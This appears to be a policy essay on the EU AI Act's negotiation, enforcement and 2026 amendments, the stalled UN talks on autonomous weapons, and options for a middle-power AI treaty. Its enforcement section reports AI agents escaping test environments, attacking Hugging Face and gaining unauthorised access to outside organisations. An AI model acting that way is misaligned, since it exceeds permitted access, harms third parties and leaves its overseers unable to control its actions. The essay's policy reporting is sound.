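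France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach as ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Despite their size, the three needed at least one more state to block it. Under the EU treaties, most laws pass the Council by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

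Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the EU's population at about 450.4 million in January 2025. Germany had 83.6 million people (18.6%), France 68.6 million (15.2%) and Italy 58.9 million (13.1%). The shares were almost the same in 2023.

| States refusing their support | Share of EU population | Can they block a law? |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy | 46.9% | No, because there are only three |
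| France, Germany, Italy and Malta | 47.0% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Poland and Malta | 36.6% | Yes |
| France, Poland, Hungary and Austria | 27.5% | No, because they have too few people |

If the three alone had refused, the other 24 states would have represented just 53% of the EU's population, short of the required 65%. But the treaty treats a qualified majority as reached when fewer than four states withhold support, which prevents three large countries from blocking Council decisions by themselves.

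This offered little protection, since the three governments needed only one more state of any size. Malta, with about 570,000 people, would have been enough. The Spanish presidency therefore had good reason to offer concessions. But the three governments' threat depended on their staying together. If Germany left, France and Italy would have 28.3% of the EU's population and need at least two partners with about 7% between them. If Italy left as well, and Spain stood by the deal it had brokered, France would have needed states with nearly half the combined population of the remaining 23.

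### Why the three gave way

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after talks that Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. Three days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was about to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced at the end of January that his government would accept the text, citing improvements for smaller businesses. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed it. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May.

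The public record only partly explains why the three governments retreated. They had won some of what they wanted. The code of practice gave companies a role in working out the details, and the heaviest duties applied to very large models. In December 2023, few models besides OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were likely to qualify, so the rules burdened Mistral's American competitors more than Mistral.

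The Act also covered much besides general-purpose models, so a government that voted it down would have lost the single set of European requirements that many businesses wanted and the exceptions for police and national security that member states had fought for. With parliamentary elections four months away, there was no time to negotiate again. Once Germany agreed, France could no longer expect to win a vote and had little to gain by opposing the Act, and it could still influence the guidelines and the code.

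Because the rules needed only a qualified majority of governments, the most reluctant one did not determine how strict they could be. The final rules were stricter than the three-state paper but looser in several respects than Parliament's text.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three-state paper, November 2023 | Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of developers' duties | The law | Codes of conduct | The law, with codes of practice as one way to comply | The law, with codes of practice as one way to comply |
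| Models with extra duties | Generative models | None | Those posing systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁶ training operations | Those posing systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Who must evaluate a model | All foundation-model developers | Nobody, by law | All general-purpose developers | Developers of systemic-risk models |

The changes between the Spanish draft and the final text, shown in the last two columns, helped both sides. The computing threshold fell by a factor of ten, which brought more models under the stricter rules. The final threshold is a tenth of the one California later chose for SB 53. The Spanish draft's second measure, 10,000 registered business users in the EU, became one of the factors the Commission may consider when it designates a model. But the duty to evaluate models, which the Spanish draft had placed on every developer, now applied only above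 the threshold.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models and run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack.

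Advocates conceded a lot to get this. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two general duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. Companies do most of the assessment themselves and do not need a licence before release. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. This exclusion got much less public attention than the three-state paper, but by October 2026 lawyers were arguing about a similar exemption in the Act.

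### Did ChatGPT cause a rushed law?

Uuk argues that European institutions had noticed the gap in the law before ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore", and that they then adapted the law successfully. He rejects the popular story that ChatGPT surprised the legislators and exposed an obsolete law.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's original proposal, has a much harsher view. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post strongly critical of the Act, summarises his September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. Mazzini said ChatGPT created enormous time pressure and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". In his view, legislators should have started a separate, more careful process instead of adding a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law. He said everyone was eager to pass something because their terms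 were ending in 2024.

The documents support Uuk on when people noticed the problem and Mazzini on what happened next. Governments were discussing general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT, but the Slovenian draft largely exempted the developers, and the Czech one left their duties for later. The special category for systemic risk appeared only after ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have adopted some rules for general-purpose systems, but most likely later and through the Commission.

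The final negotiations were also rushed. The Spanish draft of 28 November, ten days before the deal, still had a placeholder for one definition. In it, Spain asked governments to accept a new regulatory body and a new category of model at the same time. But legislators had more than a year after ChatGPT's release to work on the text, longer than Congress spent on many famous laws passed after disasters.

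Haste does not explain every objection to the Act. Mazzini told the newspaper that he now doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all, so a slower process might not have satisfied him. Silicon Continent admits that many of the provisions it objects to most, including the treatment of educational software as high-risk, were in the Act before ChatGPT. The vagueness was also partly deliberate. Uuk argues that legislators left the details to a code so that the Commission could update expectations without reopening the law. This also gave companies another chance to negotiate.

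### The code of practice

Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models.

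Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act still applies to both companies, though each may now have more work to prove that it complies.

The code matters most where the Act is unclear, as it is on testing by outside experts. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, has described such testing as an obligation under the Act, as quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing, but its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as possibilities. The code calls for external evaluators in many cases. If a company that hadn't signed the code relied only on its own staff, the Commission might have to persuade a court that the Act requires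 more.

Silicon Continent criticizes the code and its guidelines for running to hundreds of pages that bind nobody and add to the confusion. The criticism is fair for small developers, but without these documents the largest ones would have had to argue over the meaning of "systemic risk" with almost no written guidance.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The first large change to the Act concerned its rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, credit and education, rather than those for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital laws. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that ambassadors confirmed a compromise with Parliament on 13 May 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91*,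 a page from its official guide to the Act, incorporates the amendments as of 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The duties for most high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The Act generally does not cover high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their makers significantly change the design, so a company that sells hiring software in 2027 may avoid the requirements for years afterwards.

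Business and political leaders had asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also wanted a pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, said the EU should suspend the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks, and judge models by the risks they had demonstrated. In November France and Germany, two of the three governments that had objected in 2023, jointly asked for a 12-month delay. They eventually got a change to the Act, though in a different chapter from the one they had opposed.

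The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. The European technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements were late, and without them companies would have had to guess how to comply. The blog Silicon Continent mentions an American entrepreneur who planned to stay out of Europe because his adaptive teaching software would soon be "illegal" there. According to the blog, the software would be high-risk and subject to many requirements, but only a feature that inferred pupils' emotions would be banned. Clearer guidance would help founders who confuse requirements with a ban, but it is less obvious that they need another 16 months.

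Digital-rights groups and unions lost most from the delay because the high-risk chapter covers the harms they campaign on. Groups in the same coalition that worried about catastrophic risk lost little, because the law's duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates. One likely reason the high-risk rules were much easier to postpone is that the model duties already applied and most large developers had signed the code, so a delay would have helped those developers less.

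The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that from 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X under another law, after sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok spread on the platform. The timing suggests that the scandal helped bring about the ban, although the ban was also easy to add to a bill that governments already wanted to pass.

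A less visible change concerned who enforces the Act. In April the Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating how the Commission's AI Office and national authorities should split responsibility for AI products built by the developer of the underlying model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office now oversees these products and can inspect their providers' premises. OpenAI, for example, deals mainly with one regulator for both GPT-6 and ChatGPT.

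### The first months of enforcement

Legislators delayed enforcement until a year after the duties began, to give developers time to prepare. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

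The Commission has enforcement powers but few staff to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for all AI safety staff at the AI Office. They can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists. *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a Future of Life Institute page, describes detailed rules that took effect on 10 August. These rules cover how developers must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission runs cases that may end in a fine.

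The US government was already hostile to European technology rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with very serious consequences. Campaigners and researchers still urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, said the first three to six months of enforcement could set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

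The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers before EU authorities. One set of requests covered safety, including security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

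The safety questions soon focused on that summer's escapes. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them inadequate and sent formal requests. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that both companies and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). The same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on losing control of models.

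On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies for further information on how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Virkkunen told ECO that both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. If she is right, a duty to report incidents can't reveal all of them, because developers can report only those they notice.

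The Commission had announced no breach or fine when Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* covered the October requests, and it was still gathering information in late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, then asked EU leaders to support the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups also wanted the AI Office to be able to check companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare.

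The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers quoted in the press think the exemption covers an accident during an internal test. But Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

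Both readings are plausible. An exemption for research makes sense while the research stays in the laboratory, and Slovenia added one in 2021 for AI used solely for research. Its officials are unlikely to have expected a model under test to break into another company's systems. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when the test took place. Either company can appeal to the EU's courts if the Commission fines it, and judges will then have to decide what the exemption covers.

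## Can willing states make a treaty when powerful states refuse?

France gave up its resistance to the AI Act partly because it could no longer expect to win a vote. Governments that negotiate a treaty by consensus cannot outvote anyone, so one determined state can block agreement indefinitely. The others can weaken the text, keep waiting, or leave the talks and write a treaty without that state. Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons have weakened texts and waited since 2014, and after a disappointing conference in November 2026 some of them may leave.

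### Twelve years of talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has asked for binding rules since 2013, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Governments took up the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. Members add a protocol for each kind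 of weapon they agree to limit, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The campaign therefore reached the agenda stage within about a year and then stalled. CCW members decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have most often used this rule to block negotiations. Human Rights Watch helped found the coalition, but the meeting records support its complaint.

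At a review conference in December 2021, most members asked for a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts that Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The conference only told a group of government experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". When the group met in March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its officials could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The dispute took up two of the five days, and the delegates spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July, Russia and India tried to stop campaigners from commenting on the draft report. The United States, although it had opposed a binding instrument, was among the many governments that defended the campaigners' right to speak.

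In 2023 the members gave the experts a narrower task, to agree on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The last session opened on 31 August 2026 with 30 hours of meeting time left, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026). Its writer, a South Korean peace campaigner who attended, describes long arguments over word order. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted the definition to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the final text has "the specific group of targets". Pakistan warned that this wording might exclude a weapon that chose its own victims from a general profile, such as people in uniform carrying guns.

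The phrase "human judgment and control" also became "control and human judgment". The United States wanted this order, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported it. Egypt objected that a state could then claim to comply by fitting a safety device to the machine. But Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence requiring people to judge what is needed to comply with the laws of war and to do it, however they exercise control. On the last day the delegations negotiated in a closed room until three the next morning, while campaigners waited outside and asked for news during the breaks. The Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 states had accepted the result, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

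### Do the existing laws of war suffice?

Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Using an autonomous weapon that can't meet these standards is already illegal, and banning one that can would deprive armies of a lawful weapon. Russia, India and the United States have also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia pointed out that a machine does not panic. Frightened and exhausted soldiers do kill people by mistake, so a ban on a more accurate weapon could lead to more deaths. These governments also want to be free to develop weapons that may decide wars, but that motive doesn't make their legal argument wrong.

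Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but doubt that a machine can follow it. Soldiers may not attack someone who is wounded or surrendering, for example. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), said current technology cannot understand the contextual signals a human would notice. A commander also has to foresee the effects of an attack to judge whether it is proportionate, which is difficult without knowing where or when the attack will happen. If the machine kills the wrong people, prosecutors may find nobody who intended or could have predicted the deaths.

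The two sides often have different weapons in mind. A drone that hunts people in a city raises all of these problems, but a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles raises few, so most supporters want to ban some systems and only regulate others. They also have a precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which CCW members adopted even though the laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A specific rule avoids arguments over whether each attack was legal after people have died. General law mostly leaves states to judge their own weapons beforehand. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check that new weapons are legal. The United States and Israel never joined it, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

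### The vote in New York

The UN General Assembly gives campaigners a forum where no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

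| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support has hardly changed, even though the committee has asked for more over time. In 2023 it only stressed that the matter was urgent and asked for a report, according to the United Nations. By 2025 it was calling on CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The opponents have changed. India voted no in 2023 but was not among the five in 2026, whereas the United States neither opposed the first resolution nor abstained on it.

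An Assembly resolution is only a recommendation, so governments can vote for it without committing to act. Fewer governments supported proposals that would have committed them. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) counts nearly 100 countries that pushed for quick adoption of binding rules at the November conference. WGCU counts at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable, including France, Germany and Italy. China's position is in between. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri told Excélsior that Beijing is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument once "conditions have matured".

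### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners wanted to move faster. Three organisations asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and the ICRC also wanted a year. The United States had suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

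Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It had been trying to keep the EU from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine, so at least part of the dispute was not about autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the drafting took place behind closed doors. Some of what he reports about the delegations' motives is therefore hearsay, but he is more specific about the successive draft wordings.

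| Time | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as a possible replacement for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly specifying and codifying existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
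| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority supported the first proposal. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind, and Russia also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text in September and again in November. The advocacy groups quoted by the Los Angeles Times mostly blamed Russia. Since each government could rely on the other's objection, outsiders cannot tell whether either would have kept objecting alone.

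The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road". The outcome does improve on the 2021 mandate, because the experts must now develop an instrument instead of "possible measures", and they have a deadline. But the members must agree by consensus on its legal force, so Russia and the United States can object again in 2028.

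### How campaigners got around the veto on landmines

Campaigners against antipersonnel landmines faced the same obstacle in the 1990s. The first CCW review conference tightened the existing rules on mines but did not ban the weapons. A group of governments and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines then obtained a treaty outside the CCW, through what became known as the Ottawa Process. An Agenda for Action describes the method in enough detail to list its steps.

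1. A government offered to lead. In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa to plan a strategy. At the end, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.
2. A core group organised the work. It included Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa, and states discussed the text at four meetings in Europe and Africa during the first half of 1997.
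3. The organisers admitted only willing states to the final negotiations. Full participants had to sign a declaration that they would conclude a treaty that year, and everyone else could come as an observer.
4. The participants replaced consensus with a two-thirds vote on matters of substance. They never had to use it, but a reluctant government knew that it could lose.
5. Campaigners and mine survivors worked beside the diplomats. They obtained provisions on help for victims and lobbied against American proposals for a geographical exception and looser definitions.

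The negotiators adopted the treaty in September 1997, 121 states signed it in December, and it entered into force in March 1999. The whole negotiation took less time than the Council of Europe's committee spent on its AI convention. In terms of the earlier veto-player example, the organisers changed which states could veto the text before settling it.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area and leave some unexploded. Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon in 2006, and a few months later several states blocked negotiations at a CCW review conference. Norway announced its own process on the conference's last day. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The core group wrote the drafts itself and avoided putting every disputed alternative in brackets, a UN habit that helped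 opponents dilute the text in November 2026.

Supporters of a treaty can also switch to another forum within the UN. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The Assembly can open negotiations too, as it did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### What the absent states did afterwards

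China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. Even so, the United States gradually stopped deploying antipersonnel mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would end production, citing fewer orders and the political climate. By 2022, the treaties' member states had destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines and 99% of their declared stocks of cluster munitions.

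It is harder to show that the landmine treaty caused American restraint. US forces had last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in 1991, six years before the treaty, so the army may have been giving up a weapon it no longer needed much. The restraint also proved reversible. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, while Russia used both extensively. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the landmine treaty because they decided that they might need mines to defend themselves. Burkhalter (2026) mentions the withdrawals as a setback in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*.

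Three conditions had made the original bans easier. The victims were visible, and many came to the negotiations. The rule was simple, because a state either gave up the weapon or did not. Most governments also lost little militarily by giving it up, at least until 2022. Human Rights Watch puts more weight on procedure, citing a common purpose, voting, deadlines and wide participation. But it draws its lessons from three treaties that succeeded, and the third is weak evidence that procedure alone is enough. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 had all four features and 68 parties by October 2022, yet no state with nuclear weapons has joined it or disarmed because of it.

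Autonomous weapons meet the conditions only partly. More than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 came from drone strikes, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, but nobody knows how many of those drones chose their own targets. In August the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon against people. Governments did not agree on a definition until September. Giving up these weapons also looks like a large military sacrifice. Many drones in Ukraine already use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres, which lets them hit a target after jamming has cut off the pilot.

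The case for leaving the CCW is nevertheless stronger than it was before the conference. Supporters have a definition, a list of elements and a large majority, and another two years of talks may produce only guidelines. An outside treaty could require its members to prosecute people who build or sell such weapons, which would be useful because, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR, individuals and criminal groups can already buy or make them. But governments that left would lose the chance to bind Russia and the United States in 2028, and might get a treaty among countries that have few autonomous weapons to give up. Much depends on France, Germany and Italy, which want binding rules but are also rearming. If they stayed in the CCW to avoid a break with Washington, the treaty would have less military significance and less funding.

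States can negotiate inside and outside the CCW at the same time. In 2025 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, urged governments to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings", quoted in the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025). Serious negotiations outside the CCW might make a binding CCW protocol more likely, because the objectors would then have to choose between helping to write a protocol and letting other states write a treaty without them.

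### Whom would a frontier AI treaty reach?

Willing states could use the Ottawa method for frontier AI. They would have no blocked forum to leave, since no international body has a mandate to negotiate binding rules for AI developers worldwide. Many countries owned landmines, so a treaty with 121 signatories removed a lot of them. But most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so if those two countries stayed out, most parties to an AI treaty would have no leading developers to regulate. A few developers are based elsewhere, such as Mistral in Paris and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

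The idea of acting without the powerful states has become popular among middle powers, countries that are rich or influential but cannot dominate AI alone. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that such countries had to act together, and spoke of avoiding a choice "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are companies that run enormous data centres. A coalition could try to influence foreign developers through its markets, its role in making chips, or public disapproval.

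Willing states have had the most success using access to their markets. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how this works in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). When a large market has a strict rule, foreign companies comply to keep their customers there. If making a separate version for that market costs more than selling one compliant version everywhere, they follow the rule worldwide. They may then support the same rule at home so that their competitors have to pay for compliance too.

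This reasoning fits some duties better than others. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release to satisfy European regulators, customers elsewhere benefit at no extra cost. A company can much more easily limit a change to Europe when it switches off a single feature or releases the whole product there later. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld an image-processing model from the EU and blamed regulatory uncertainty. Most large developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which is evidence that they want to stay in the market but weaker evidence that Europe changed what they do elsewhere, because safety frameworks are also part of the Seoul commitments and California's law.

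Rules tied to market access also leave some of the risk uncovered. A company can train a powerful model, use it for its own research and never sell it in Europe. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a test that the AI Act may not cover. Campaigners who worry most about losing control of AI would therefore get the least from a treaty that regulates sales.

A coalition would start from uneven national laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. However, the highest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and Canada and Britain have not passed an AI law. A treaty could raise these countries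 to a common standard, but most of them could already have adopted stricter rules and chose not to.

Chips offer more leverage in theory. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and two South Korean companies supply much of the memory. If their governments agreed to cut off data centres that broke a treaty, no developer could expand for long. The Netherlands has already shown that such controls are possible by restricting ASML's sales to China, but it did so at Washington's urging. ASML also depends on American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so these governments would take a far greater risk than Canada or Norway did over landmines.

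Stigma is easier to apply, but its effects are harder to predict. It probably helped persuade Textron to stop making cluster munitions, even though its government had rejected the treaty. AI companies also need investors, staff and a decent reputation. But unlike landmines, their products are helpful to hundreds of millions of people every day, so disapproval would have to attach to a particular practice that most people can recognise as wrong.

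### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an attempt to identify such practices. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported it at the start. They asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement, on what AI must never do or be used to do. Their examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting systems copy themselves without human control. The call leaves governments to choose the red lines, so people with different fears could sign it.

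In early December 2026 there was still no such agreement, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The deadline was not absurd, since the landmine campaigners needed only 14 months, but they had a host government, a core group and a draft treaty within a few months of starting. The red-lines campaign has a list of possible prohibitions. To follow the Ottawa example, it next needs to find a foreign minister willing to invite other governments to a conference and set a date for signing.

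Governments can disagree even on an apparently easy red line, and a state that accepts a principle may still refuse to let a majority of other states write it down. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. A year earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had jointly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers may have objected less to the rule itself than to the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons.

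The UN's newer bodies for civilian AI avoid this problem by not writing rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without telling governments what to do, and the dialogue lets governments compare policies. They could make it harder to deny a risk, and smaller countries could use the meetings to find partners. Any treaty negotiation would need a separate mandate, which a majority in the Assembly could give without American or Chinese consent.

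### The case against a middle-power treaty

Critics of the middle-power strategy can point out that American developers need middle powers' markets, but middle powers also need the developers' models. European companies and ministries use American models, which developers can withhold, and President Trump has already threatened the EU over its fines. If a coalition closed its market to developers that refused inspection, its hospitals and businesses would lose access to those models, while the developers would keep a large home market. Governments that foresee this may write a treaty that has no effect on American companies and mainly burdens Mistral, a French developer.

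A treaty might also do harm by making the problem look solved. Ministers could claim credit for signing it while the most capable AI systems remained outside its rules, and diplomats would have less time for talks with the United States and China. Supporters can answer that neither government is seeking their advice. A finished text would be useful if American policy changed, just as Kefauver's bill was in 1962. Members could also train inspectors and develop technical tests and rules for reporting incidents, which a larger agreement would need anyway. This defence is convincing only if the treaty is open to the United States and China and gives them some reason to join.

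The United States and China have started their own talks. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The announcement created no legal duties for either country or any developer. But these two governments have direct authority over most frontier developers, so even a modest rule that both accepted could matter more than an ambitious one they ignored.

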